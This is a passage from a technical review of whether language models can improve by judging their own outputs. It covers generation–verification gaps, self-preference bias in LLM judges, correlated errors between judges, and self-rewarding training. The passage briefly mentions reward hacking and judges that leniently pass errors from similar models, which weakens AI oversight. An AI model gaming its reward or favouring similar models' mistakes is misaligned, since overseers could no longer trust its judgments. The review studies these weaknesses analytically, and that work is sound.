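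The gap also depends on the filter's threshold. With multiple-choice verification, the gap grew as the filter became stricter and then shrank, while with chain-of-thought scores it kept growing. Most models had the same best threshold on GSM8K, so a developer can look for the threshold on a small model and use it on a large one, though it may not suit another task. The published gaps use the thresholds that worked best, so they are slightly overstated.

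Part of the gap may also come from formatting. The chain-of-thought and tournament prompts included an instruction to mark down any solution that lacked a set phrase introducing the final answer, and a response counted as correct only if it ended with the right answer. Some of the judge's gain could therefore come from rejecting badly formatted responses without checking any mathematics.

Scores from the different formats correlated only weakly, which suggests that their errors differ. The team therefore kept only responses that passed several formats at once. For Qwen-2 1.5B, multiple choice alone gained 5.3 points, chain-of-thought scores alone 2.8, and the two together 7.7. For Qwen-2 72B, no single format gained more than 2.5 points, but all three (multiple choice and both chain-of-thought formats) together gained 3.7. Combining formats didn't make up for a harmful one in Qwen-1.5 14B,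 which still lost 5.6 points with all three. Combining useful formats can also reduce the gain. Llama-3.1 8B gained 4.3 points with multiple choice alone but only 3.0 with all three.

### Model size and newer models

Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves, because nearly all of these models' gaps are zero or negative. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that very small models get almost nothing from writing out a critique. All three of their example models gained less than one point with chain-of-thought judgments. The broader conclusion fits Qwen-1.5 0.5B well, but the other two, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, gained between two and five points when multiple-choice judgments were used to select the best responses to each question.

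Among larger models, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute. With chain-of-thought scores, it rose from 1.6% for Qwen-2 0.5B to 10.0% at 1.5B, 13.7% at 7B and 14.3% at 72B. The absolute gap showed no such trend, measuring 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.1 points for the same four models, because stronger models have fewer errors left to remove. The researchers suggest that the relative gap may grow linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, but the results follow that pattern only roughly. Qwen-1.5 7B, for example, had a smaller relative gap than the 4B model in the same family, and the trend disappeared in two of the three families of chat models they tested.

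They then varied the writer and the judge separately. A stronger judge widened the gap when the writer was fixed, while a stronger writer narrowed it when the judge was fixed, because the writer's remaining mistakes were harder to detect. A weak judge working on a strong writer's answers sometimes had no positive gap. In self-feedback, the same model is both writer and judge, so a better model judges better but also makes mistakes that are harder to detect.

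Among more recent models, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found no simple relation between a model's size and how well it verifies its own answers. The larger of two Qwen models did better than the smaller, but an 8B model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was less reliable than its size would suggest. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine tasks and found very little gain from self-verification in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, although these were among the best at solving the problems. Older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained more.

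One proposed explanation for the small gains is that reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older model families. These counts don't prove that the checking caused the small gains, but the explanation makes sense because a model that has already used its judgment to correct an answer has less to gain from applying it again. Judges from other model families still helped these models, partly because models tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own. A gap measured on an older model, or on a base model before reasoning training, is therefore a poor guide to how much self-feedback will help a current model.

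### Why easy checking in theory may not help

Most of the models that Song and colleagues tested on sudoku gained little or nothing from filtering their answers by their own verdicts, though sudoku seems ideal for self-feedback. Solving a large puzzle can take an enormous search, but checking a finished one only means looking for repeated numbers. On 288 puzzles with a 4-by-4 grid, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% on an average attempt, and filtering added 17 percentage points, nearly tripling its accuracy. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% and gained nothing, and the 70B versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 had gaps near zero or below it. Yet many of the models that didn't improve on sudoku had improved on GSM8K, where checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it.

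Computational complexity theory compares how the work of solving and checking grows as puzzles get larger, assuming that an algorithm does both without error. It doesn't describe how well a particular model handles a small grid. There are only 288 valid ways to fill a 4-by-4 grid, so even solving is easy for a program. To check a grid, a language model has to read the digits correctly, apply the rule to every row, column and quadrant, and combine the results. If it writes "no repetition" after each row regardless of the digits, it will accept right and wrong grids equally often, and the odds rule gives no gain. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pretraining data included many worked corrections of mathematics but few of sudoku. They offered this explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it.

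Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had made the theoretical objection earlier, in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They argued that if a language model mostly retrieves patterns similar to those in its training data, the formal difficulty of a task should have little effect on its performance. They had GPT-4 solve arithmetic puzzles, color graphs so that no connected points shared a color, and plan how to rearrange blocks. After each attempt, GPT-4 criticized its own solution and tried again if it found a fault. The self-criticism made the results worse in almost all of these tasks, largely because GPT-4 rejected valid solutions.

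Small error rates at each step can make a judge reject most correct answers. Checking a 4-by-4 sudoku with seven starting numbers takes 19 steps: seven to confirm the starting numbers, and four each for rows, columns and quadrants. If the judge gets each step right 95% of the time, it passes a correct grid only about 38% of the time. In best-of-N, these false rejections mostly waste samples, provided the judge rejects wrong grids even more often. In a loop that revises every rejected answer, they make the model abandon correct solutions.

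When Stechly and colleagues replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a program that checked solutions correctly, performance rose substantially. Most of the gain remained when they gave GPT-4 no feedback and repeated the original prompt until the program accepted an answer. Most of the benefit therefore came from reliable selection rather than from the criticism.

Everyday planning is harder still, because some of its requirements depend on common sense and no simple program can check them. *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (2024) reports that models struggled to tell whether course schedules met time and capacity limits. They did poorly even at ranking two travel plans, which best-of-two requires.

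Easy checking still helps once a model can carry out the check, as the larger model's success at sudoku shows. Lu and colleagues found a consistent pattern in a wider comparison, where judges helped more on sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on factual questions. Judges also helped less on multiplying matrices, where the model had no obvious shortcut for checking the result.

### Factual questions

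The previous section's rule of thumb predicts little gain from self-feedback on recalling facts, and Song and colleagues found almost none on Natural Questions, a collection of trivia questions. The Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41% correctly, depending on their size, and filtering raised each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the other model families, the gains were similarly small or negative. The team tested only the multiple-choice format for verification on these questions, so the models judged each answer without reasoning about it first.

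*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that models can hold more factual knowledge than their answers or stated judgments reveal. The researchers collected 1,000 answers from each of three models to each of about 1,700 questions on subjects such as authors and record labels. They measured how often different scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one, which is the same quantity as the judge's accuracy in the best-of-two example. The best scores came from a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the model's own probabilities or its answers when asked about correctness. Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy by 12% relative to greedy decoding.

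The researchers trained the probe on questions with known answers, so this gain depended partly on outside labels, not on self-feedback alone. The gain was also limited because the model sometimes never produced the right answer for the probe to pick. For 9% of the questions, the model failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts, even though the probe ranked it above every wrong answer once the researchers added it by hand.

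Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre studied how such differences arise during training in *The Future of Facts* (2026). They taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease, using ten differently worded sentences for each. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to give the answers and, separately, to judge whether answers they were shown were right. The models learned to recognize the facts before they could produce them. This gap usually closed with more training but reopened when training moved on to unrelated facts, because the models lost the ability to produce answers faster than the ability to recognize them.

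When the researchers replaced an answer in the training data, the models began giving the new one but still accepted the old one. A judge that accepts both can't tell which is current, so its labels are little use for correcting outdated answers.

The same pattern appeared in leading models of early 2026. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 got about half right. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. By the odds rule, a judge with those rates would raise accuracy from 50% to about 87%. There was less room for a gap on recent facts with heavy press coverage, because the models could already produce them, and little on very obscure facts, because the models could neither produce nor verify them.

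The 87% figure is probably too optimistic for self-feedback. Davidson and colleagues created wrong scores by changing the real ones by up to ten points, while in self-feedback the wrong answers are the model's own guesses. The gaps in knowledge that led a model to a wrong guess may also lead it to accept that guess. They didn't test best-of-N, so their findings don't overturn the Natural Questions results.

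Davidson and colleagues suggest that the earlier test found no gap because the models had already learned those facts thoroughly. That can't fully explain the result for models that got most of the answers wrong, but it could be partly right if each model knew some facts well and others not at all, with few in between. The format may also have mattered, since Davidson's team had models reason before each verdict and Song's team didn't.

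The two teams also define "gap" differently. Davidson's team subtracts accuracy at answering from accuracy at judging, even though guessing scores about 50% on judging and almost nothing on answering. By that measure, the smallest GPT-5.4 model has one of the largest gaps, 39 points, because it scored 39% on judging and about 0% on answering. But its judgments were less accurate than guessing, and it produced almost no correct answers to select, so its gap by Song's definition would be about zero.

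## Testing whether a model recognizes its own mistakes

The main threat to self-feedback is that the judge makes the same mistakes as the writer. A model that is wrong about the cause of a disease will write the wrong cause and then accept it as correct. It may still catch other models' mistakes, so testing it on those can overstate how well it will judge its own answers.

Suppose a policy answers 20% of questions correctly, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of other models' wrong answers. By the odds rule, filtering should raise accuracy to 43%. But if the judge accepts 70% of the policy's own wrong answers, filtering raises accuracy only to 24%.

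### Early comparisons of judging and writing

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, covering dialogue, summarization, reading comprehension and common sense. Each task had two versions, one that involved writing a response and one that involved choosing the correct response from a list. At least one of the two models beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models did so on seven.

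In a news summarization task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate in both cases. The researchers also had the models write passages and then answer questions about them, and the models often answered incorrectly.

This comparison shows that, by human standards, the models were worse at judging than at writing. It doesn't show whether their judgments could have improved their writing, because the options in the choosing task weren't their own attempts.

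Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models recognize their own mistakes. They sampled several answers to each question from a model, then asked the same model to pick the best one. They subtracted the average score of a randomly picked answer from the average score of the model's choice. This difference is the generation–verification gap for a judge that selects one answer.

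The table shows percent accuracy before and after selection for five of the 14 models. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions.

| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 44.0 → 46.2 | 53.2 → 56.4 | 28.9 → 29.4 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
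| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 92.2 → 92.8 | 64.2 → 65.3 | 56.2 → 55.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 |

In 54 of 56 tests, the gain was not statistically significant. That is a weaker result than finding no gain, because the tests assumed no advantage unless the data showed otherwise. The strongest models had small positive differences on nearly every task. The scoring also slightly disadvantaged the model as a judge, because it received the score of its worst answer whenever it failed to name a valid option. This usually happened less than 5% of the time, but many of the differences were only a point or two.

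In a further experiment, the team replaced the models' wrong answers with ones that were easier to spot. On TriviaQA they used correct answers to other questions, and on GSM8K they multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100. Selection improved on both, and by a large margin on TriviaQA. The models could evidently compare options and follow the instructions, so their earlier difficulty came from how plausible their own mistakes were.

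### Comparing a model's own errors with other models' errors

A judge that accepts more of its own wrong answers than of another model's doesn't necessarily have a blind spot for its own errors. Its errors may simply be harder for anyone to catch. To tell these explanations apart, developers need a second judge. Suppose judge A accepts 60% of its own wrong answers and 40% of B's:

| Judge | A's wrong answers accepted | B's wrong answers accepted |
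|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B, if A's errors are just more convincing | 60% | 40% |
| B, if each model favors its own errors | 40% | 60% |

For *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked every step in solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to difficult mathematics problems, and each model then judged the steps. Gemini caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. *Hard2Verify* connects this with earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes were probably harder to spot.

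The same data give some support to self-feedback. On most problems, the percentage of its own steps on which each model agreed with the annotators was higher than the percentage it had gotten right. A judge that accepted every step would have had equal percentages, so the models must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

A full test compares several writers and judges:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and sample answers from the policy and from other models of similar ability.
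2. Have every model judge every answer in a fresh conversation, using the same prompt and without naming the writer.
3. Calculate how often each judge accepts each writer's wrong answers.
4. Check whether judges accept their own wrong answers more often than the judge's general leniency and the writer's general persuasiveness would predict.
5. Calculate how often each judge accepts right answers, since the odds rule depends on both rates.

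Because the test requires known answers, it can't expose a moral bias that the writer and judge share.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six small open-weight models that take both images and text would accept their own wrong answers to questions from five medical image datasets. On average, they accepted 71%. After adjusting for the judges' leniency and the answers' persuasiveness, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself as when another model had. A judge that accepted half of comparable wrong answers from other models would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of that range and 90% at the high end.

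Such a judge gives very little information about whether an answer is right. On a dataset of pathology images, the models accepted about 81% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones, so acceptance raised the odds that an answer was right by only about 9%.

To test whether seeing a proposed answer sways the judge, the team hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79% of cases it gave the same answer or a compatible one. Most of the errors therefore came from how the model read the image.

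A narrower check worked better. When a model's second answer differed from its first, the team asked the model about the visual detail that would decide between them, without showing it either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the judge had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. A full procedure built on this idea, using the same model throughout, cut the share of wrong answers accepted from over 70% to about 40%.

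The researchers also used the verdicts to guide five rounds of revision. With ordinary self-verification, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With the narrower check, accuracy ended at 41.3%, so better verification prevented the decline but produced almost no improvement. Medical images are an unusually hard case. In the team's separate comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones.

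### Shared errors and self-preference

A model judging its own output may accept an error because it has learned something false, in which case it would accept the same error whoever wrote it. It may also favor text that resembles its own writing, which researchers call *self-preference*.

Self-preference is easy to mismeasure. A model that writes better answers than its rivals should rate its own higher, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each judge's scores for its own answers with trusted reference scores. A judge's votes may also be unreliable on questions it got wrong, whoever wrote the answers, because those questions tend to be hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how much more often a judge favors its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

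Self-preference still appears with careful measurement. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did. Two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers and ranked them below most competitors', but still higher than the outside judges did. Here, too, the result can depend on whether self-preference is measured by rankings or scores. One GPT model ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competitors' but gave them lower scores than other judges did, probably because it was a strict grader.

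Giving a judge a rubric doesn't stop it from favoring its own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether this is just a preference for familiar text, meaning text to which the judge assigns a high probability. Among the most familiar outputs, the ratio measuring self-preference, where 1 means none, was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. Self-preference was also stronger when the judge recognized an output as its own.

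These findings matter less when a model ranks only its own answers, because overrating all of them equally doesn't change their order. Self-preference still does harm if it favors the model's most typical answers and those are wrong, or if the judge passes every answer above a fixed score. It also distorts comparisons between models, so a developer shouldn't use the model being trained to grade its own answers against those of competing models.

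Whether a model corrects an error can also depend on where the error appears. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in a model's unfinished reply or in the user's message. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the rate of correct answers averaged 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. Tsui traces the problem to fine-tuning data, which rarely show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake.

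This suggests putting answers before the judge in a fresh conversation, as if someone else had written them. But doing so helped much less with mistakes the models had made naturally. When Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The planted errors were often simple, such as an answer that was off by one, while a model's natural errors are more likely to reflect missing knowledge.

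### Evidence from 2026

Recent studies of text models have found mixed results. In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) had two models answer questions using passages that contained all the information they needed, then had each model judge its own answers. On three of four question sets, the models answered correctly more often than they judged correctly. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Measurements of attention, which determines how much each part of the input affects the model's processing, suggest a reason. The models attended to the passage three to five times less while judging than while answering, and they barely used the answer they were supposed to check.

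A judge could still help select better answers without being right more often than the model that wrote them. The fine-tuning results are more worrying for self-feedback. Training the models to answer questions made them accept too many answers, so if the same model writes and judges, improving its answers could make it a worse judge. Training the models to judge also made their answers worse.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that using reinforcement learning to train models to judge their own solutions also improved their problem-solving. However, the training relied on correctness labels from a separate verifier, so it shows that a model can learn to judge its own work with outside help.

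The type of error may explain some of the disagreement. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, models answered multiple-choice questions and then judged their own answers. The score was how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. On difficult science questions, a 7B Qwen model scored 89% with self-verification and 56% using the average log probability of the answer's tokens. On TruthfulQA, its scores were 67% and 59%, and self-verification lowered the score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 61% to 49%. A model can often notice a slip in its reasoning, but a misconception tends to affect both its answer and its verdict. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so this explanation is only plausible.

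Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, found much stronger self-criticism. They asked models to write as someone from a particular place and time between 1831 and 1930, such as an Indian historian in the 1920s. When an answer scored below half marks, they had the model choose between it and a real text from the period. The reasoning models chose the real text 71% to 84% of the time.

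The researchers suggest that reasoning training may have changed how well models judge relative to how well they write, or that historical imitation is unusually easy to criticize. Their test was also easier than self-feedback, because the model compared an imitation with an authentic text, while in self-feedback it has to choose among its own imitations. A Claude model had also already graded the answers as weak, which would have excluded many of the faults that language models tend to miss. The result is good evidence that reasoning models can recognize some of their own flaws, but it doesn't measure how much they would gain from selecting among their own drafts.

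*When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* describes a test of whether a 1.5B Qwen base model could recognize valid reasoning better than it could produce it. The test used 51 competition problems that the model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. The model failed every criterion the researchers had set in advance. Since none of those attempts had succeeded, even a good judge would have had no correct solution to select.

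### Falling short of a perfect selector

A model can be a poor judge of its own answers and still improve its results by choosing among them. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested two recent models on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Each model produced eight solutions per problem and then picked one. For GPT-5.4-mini, at least one of the eight was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a correct one on only 41.9%. Jain reports that its choices achieved 36% of the improvement possible with perfect selection.

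The natural meaning of headroom is the distance from the accuracy of a single sample to that of a perfect selector, which always picks a correct solution if there is one. If $p$ is the single-sample accuracy, then

$$\frac{41.9-p}{54.7-p}=0.36,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx34.7$$

Counting headroom from zero would make the recovered share 77%, so the 36% must refer to some higher baseline. If that baseline is single-sample accuracy, self-selection raised accuracy from about 35% to 42%. The full headroom of 20 points divides into two parts:

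$$\underbrace{54.7-34.7}_{\text{headroom: }20.0}\;=\;\underbrace{41.9-34.7}_{\text{gap: }7.2}\;+\;\underbrace{54.7-41.9}_{\text{shortfall: }12.8}$$

The gap measures how much the model's judgment adds, and the shortfall measures how much more a perfect judge would add, so a model can have both a positive gap and a large shortfall. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that choosing the most common answer was enough to produce positive gaps on three test sets. Voting this way didn't make up the shortfall on Jain's problems, where the answers varied more.

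Jain also reports that the shortfall was larger for the stronger of the two models and concludes that it widens with capability. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a wider shortfall doesn't imply a worse judge. Suppose a weak model's accuracy is 20% with one sample, 28% with self-selection and 40% with a perfect selector, and a stronger model's figures are 40%, 60% and 80%. The shortfall grows from 12 to 20 points, but the gap between one sample and self-selection grows from 8 to 20. Drawing more samples can also widen the shortfall, because a perfect selector is more likely to find a right answer among them, while an imperfect judge has more wrong answers it could choose.

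Jain calls the shortfall a structural ceiling on self-improvement. It limits the gain from one round of selection by this judge, but training could still use the seven-point gap as a signal. The estimate is rough, since seven points on 86 problems is about six problems.

### Whether a different judge helps

If a judge shares the writer's errors, one remedy is to use a different judge. Lu and colleagues compared the solutions of 12 models using numerical representations of their text, and found that judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the writer's. This held within and across model families. Models that solved problems better accepted more of their own wrong answers, but slightly fewer from other families. Reasoning training strengthened this pattern in the Qwen models, reducing the gain from judging themselves and increasing the gain from judging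 others.

Other work also links similarity to leniency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as right when they would have given it themselves. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's company or family. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

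*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), however, found that the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. More accurate judges weren't necessarily more independent either. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, treating the judges' votes as independent produced a statistically significant winner, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not. These results compare judges with one another on preference data, so they don't contradict Lu's finding about writers and judges. One judge from another model family may catch errors that the writer misses, but using a panel of five may add little beyond that.

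The replacement judge also has to be capable enough. Jain found that a stronger judge from another model family chose correctly 3.5 percentage points more often than the model that wrote the answers, while a weaker judge chose correctly 2.3 points less often. With 86 problems, these are differences of only three and two problems, but they are consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that the generation–verification gap grows with the judge's ability.

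A common way to strengthen a judge is to give it a reference answer. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had models use their own answers as references when judging other responses. Across 11 models and 21 tasks, this made the weak relationship between skill at answering and skill at judging much stronger. This helps when choosing a judge, since a model that answers well will then tend to judge well. But in self-feedback, a model that checks its answers against another of its own answers will tend to approve any mistake it makes repeatedly.

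## Training on a model's own labels and finding where the gain came from

A model can score better after training on its own labels for reasons that have little to do with its judgment. Its answers may have become longer or better formatted, or the evaluator may share the labeler's preferences. Several experiments have shown gains from self-feedback, but they differ in how many of these explanations they rule out.

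### Labelers no larger than the policy

Lee and colleagues trained the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarize Reddit posts and to give helpful or harmless replies. The labels came from the large version of PaLM 2 in some runs and from the extra-small version in others. Before labeling summaries, the labeler wrote out its reasoning about coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

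The labeler's probabilities, averaged over both orders of presentation, form a *soft label*. The reward model learned to reproduce these probabilities, so it could distinguish a near tie from a clear win, a difference that is lost when labels record only the winner.

Because a reward model can become outdated as the policy changes, the team also tried a direct version without one. During training, the labeler rates each new response from 1 to 10, and the score is the average rating weighted by the labeler's probabilities:

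$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If a labeler assigns probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% to the ratings 6, 7 and 8, the score is their weighted average, 7.1. The reward is this score rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

Human evaluators then compared each trained policy with the model it started from. The last column estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' responses had been equally long.

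| Source of feedback | Task | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Summaries | 73% | 61% |
| Large labeler | Summaries | 71% | 59% |
| Same-size labeler | Summaries | 68% | 59% |
| Same-size labeler, direct | Summaries | 74% | 65% |
| Large labeler | Helpfulness | 63% | 61% |
| Identical checkpoint, direct | Helpfulness | 66% | not reported |

Training on the same-size labeler's labels worked almost as well as training on the large labeler's, even though the same-size labeler agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large one. Human annotators agree with one another 73% to 77% of the time on this kind of data.

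Position bias may explain part of this. On 56% of pairs, the extra-small labeler preferred the same position in both orders, almost always the second. Averaging the two orders pulls its preferences on these pairs toward a tie, which misleads the reward model less than confident errors would. If the labeler was no better than a coin flip on those pairs, it must have agreed with people on about 79% of the others to reach 62.7% overall. The same calculation gives about 84% for the large labeler, so the gap between the two labelers is much smaller on these remaining pairs than overall. The reward model trained on the small labeler's preferences matched 66.4% of held-out human choices, slightly more than the labels did, though on a different set of pairs.

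The same-size summary results are not strict self-improvement, because the labeler was instruction-tuned while the policy was fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, and the two could have learned different things. Only the helpfulness run used one checkpoint as both labeler and starting policy, and that checkpoint was also instruction-tuned. That run is good evidence that a model can make better use of its earlier training, but little evidence of what a model could do without that training.

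Length accounts for some of the improvement. Summaries from the policy trained with the large labeler averaged 164 characters, up from 132 before training. The researchers fitted a curve that predicted wins from relative length, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal lengths. This adjustment removed half of the same-size policy's advantage over a 50% win rate. For helpfulness, it lowered the large-labeler policy's win rate by only two points, so length probably explains little of the identical checkpoint's 66% win rate. On another dataset of Reddit preferences, neither human nor AI feedback produced a meaningful gain after the adjustment.

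In the most striking result, evaluators rated 88% of replies harmless after AI feedback, compared with 76% after human feedback and 64% before either. But the AI feedback came from the large model, whose prompt included two worked examples of judging which reply was more harmful. The result shows that a larger model can pass on a standard of harmlessness to a smaller one, but it isn't evidence that a model can improve its own values.

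### When a stronger labeler does the teaching

Sharma and colleagues give a reason to doubt gains that come from a stronger labeler. As the first section described, imitating GPT-4's answers worked at least as well as imitating GPT-3.5's and then training on GPT-4's preferences. They also used GPT-4 for both steps, fine-tuning on its answers for 10% of the prompts and then training on its preferences for the other 90%. The preferences added little or nothing beyond imitation, and they found the same pattern with Claude. The earlier gain from GPT-4's preferences had mostly made up for the weakness of GPT-3.5's answers.

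Their evaluation may have favored imitation somewhat. GPT-4 graded models trained to imitate GPT-4's answers, and Claude graded models trained to imitate Claude's, so self-preference could have raised those scores. An evaluator unrelated to GPT-4 or Claude would have shown whether it did.

To explain why imitation can outperform learning from feedback, the team simulated a *bandit problem*, in which a policy repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a reward. The simulation had 100 actions, ranked by true quality. The teacher's choices centered on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. One policy learned by imitating 500,000 of the teacher's choices, and another learned from 500,000 pairs of the student's choices, labeled according to true quality. Feedback improved the student, but the student still ended well below the imitator.

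The labels already reflected true quality, so a better judge would not have helped. The student's samples contained too few good actions to reinforce, which is the coverage problem from earlier. Suppose the student's choices are normally distributed around the 40th percentile. About 3 in 100,000 reach the 80th percentile if the standard deviation is 10 percentile points, compared with about 2 in 100 if it is 20.

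A student whose samples include such actions could outperform its teacher. Feedback can concentrate the student's policy on its best actions, while imitation also copies the teacher's weaker ones. Weakening the KL penalty would move the student further toward highly ranked actions but increase the risk of reward hacking.

In self-feedback, the teacher and the student are the same model, so training it to imitate its own unselected answers should change it little. The findings therefore undercut claims based on stronger labelers, but not Lee and colleagues' result, which used the same checkpoint as labeler and student.

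The benefit of feedback also varied with the base model. Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% with pairs built from its own responses and 47.6% with pairs built from Mistral 7B's. Mistral reached 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. Sharma and colleagues infer that the base model matters more than whose responses it learns from. But the swap changed only one response in each pair, because the other always came from the teacher.

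### A judge that changes with the policy

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the labeler change along with the policy. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of answering and 1,630 examples of judging, then ran this loop twice:

1. A separate, fixed chat model writes new prompts modeled on existing ones.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
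3. The same model scores each response out of five, three times over, and the scores are averaged.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one.

With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its responses also became 2.3 times as long, which the researchers acknowledge may have contributed to the gain. They compared outputs on 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote which, and their verdicts agreed with GPT-4's, but people can also favor longer answers.

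Tests with known answers showed no such improvement. Over the same two rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K's math problems and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their prompts had little to do with these skills. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a follow-up in which the model judges individual reasoning steps, also describes earlier self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics.

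The model became a better judge, but mostly before the loop began. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% to 78.7% when the researchers added the judging examples, and then to only 81.7% after the two rounds of self-feedback. The model had written the judging examples itself, but the researchers kept only those whose scores matched human rankings, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from data that people had helped to select.

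The wording of the judging prompt mattered even more. Before any training on judging, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time when it awarded points one criterion at a time. With another five-point prompt, which described each score as a level of quality, it agreed 26.6% of the time.

The loop also had other outside help. Claude 2's comparisons of outputs during training determined when to stop, and the model that wrote the prompts had its own earlier training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many self-trained judges still depend on supervised starting data, human-written prompts or human-designed judging formats. The loop needs far fewer human labels than ordinary preference training, but its results don't show how much the model's own judgment added.

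### A frozen copy as the judge

Reinforcement Learning Contemplation uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the model being trained answer unlabeled questions, asked the frozen copy whether each answer was correct, and converted its response into a reward of 0 or 1. For summaries, the copy rated each one from 1 to 10 instead.

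Their main experiment used FLAN-T5-Large, a 780-million-parameter model, on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench-Hard. The table gives the average accuracy over those tasks.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model, one greedy answer | 31.2% |
| Fine-tuning on its own most common answers | 27.4% |
| Best-of-N, chosen by the model itself | 28.4% |
| Most common of 40 answers, without training | 35.5% |
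| Reinforcement learning on its own verdicts | 37.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the true answers | 43.9% |

Training the model on its own labels produced a little under half of the gain from training on the true answers. A vote among 40 samples from the starting model produced much of the same improvement but used far more compute per question.

In the best-of-N test, the answers the model picked from its own samples were less accurate than its greedy answers, so it is unclear how its verdicts could have guided training well. Random samples may be less accurate than greedy answers, in which case selection could have improved on a random sample and still fallen short of the greedy answer. Reinforcement learning also averages over many noisy verdicts, so individual errors may matter less. Training may also have taught the model to state its answers in the expected form. For example, accuracy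 at naming geometric shapes rose from 5.2% to 17.8%, but without a control for format, we can't tell how much of that gain came from better reasoning.

Pang and colleagues attribute the gains to evaluation being easier than generation, but their direct test of this is weak. FLAN-T5-Large wrote acceptable sentences from a given set of words 27% of the time. It correctly judged whether a sentence was acceptable 42% of the time, but rejecting every sentence would have been correct 73% of the time.

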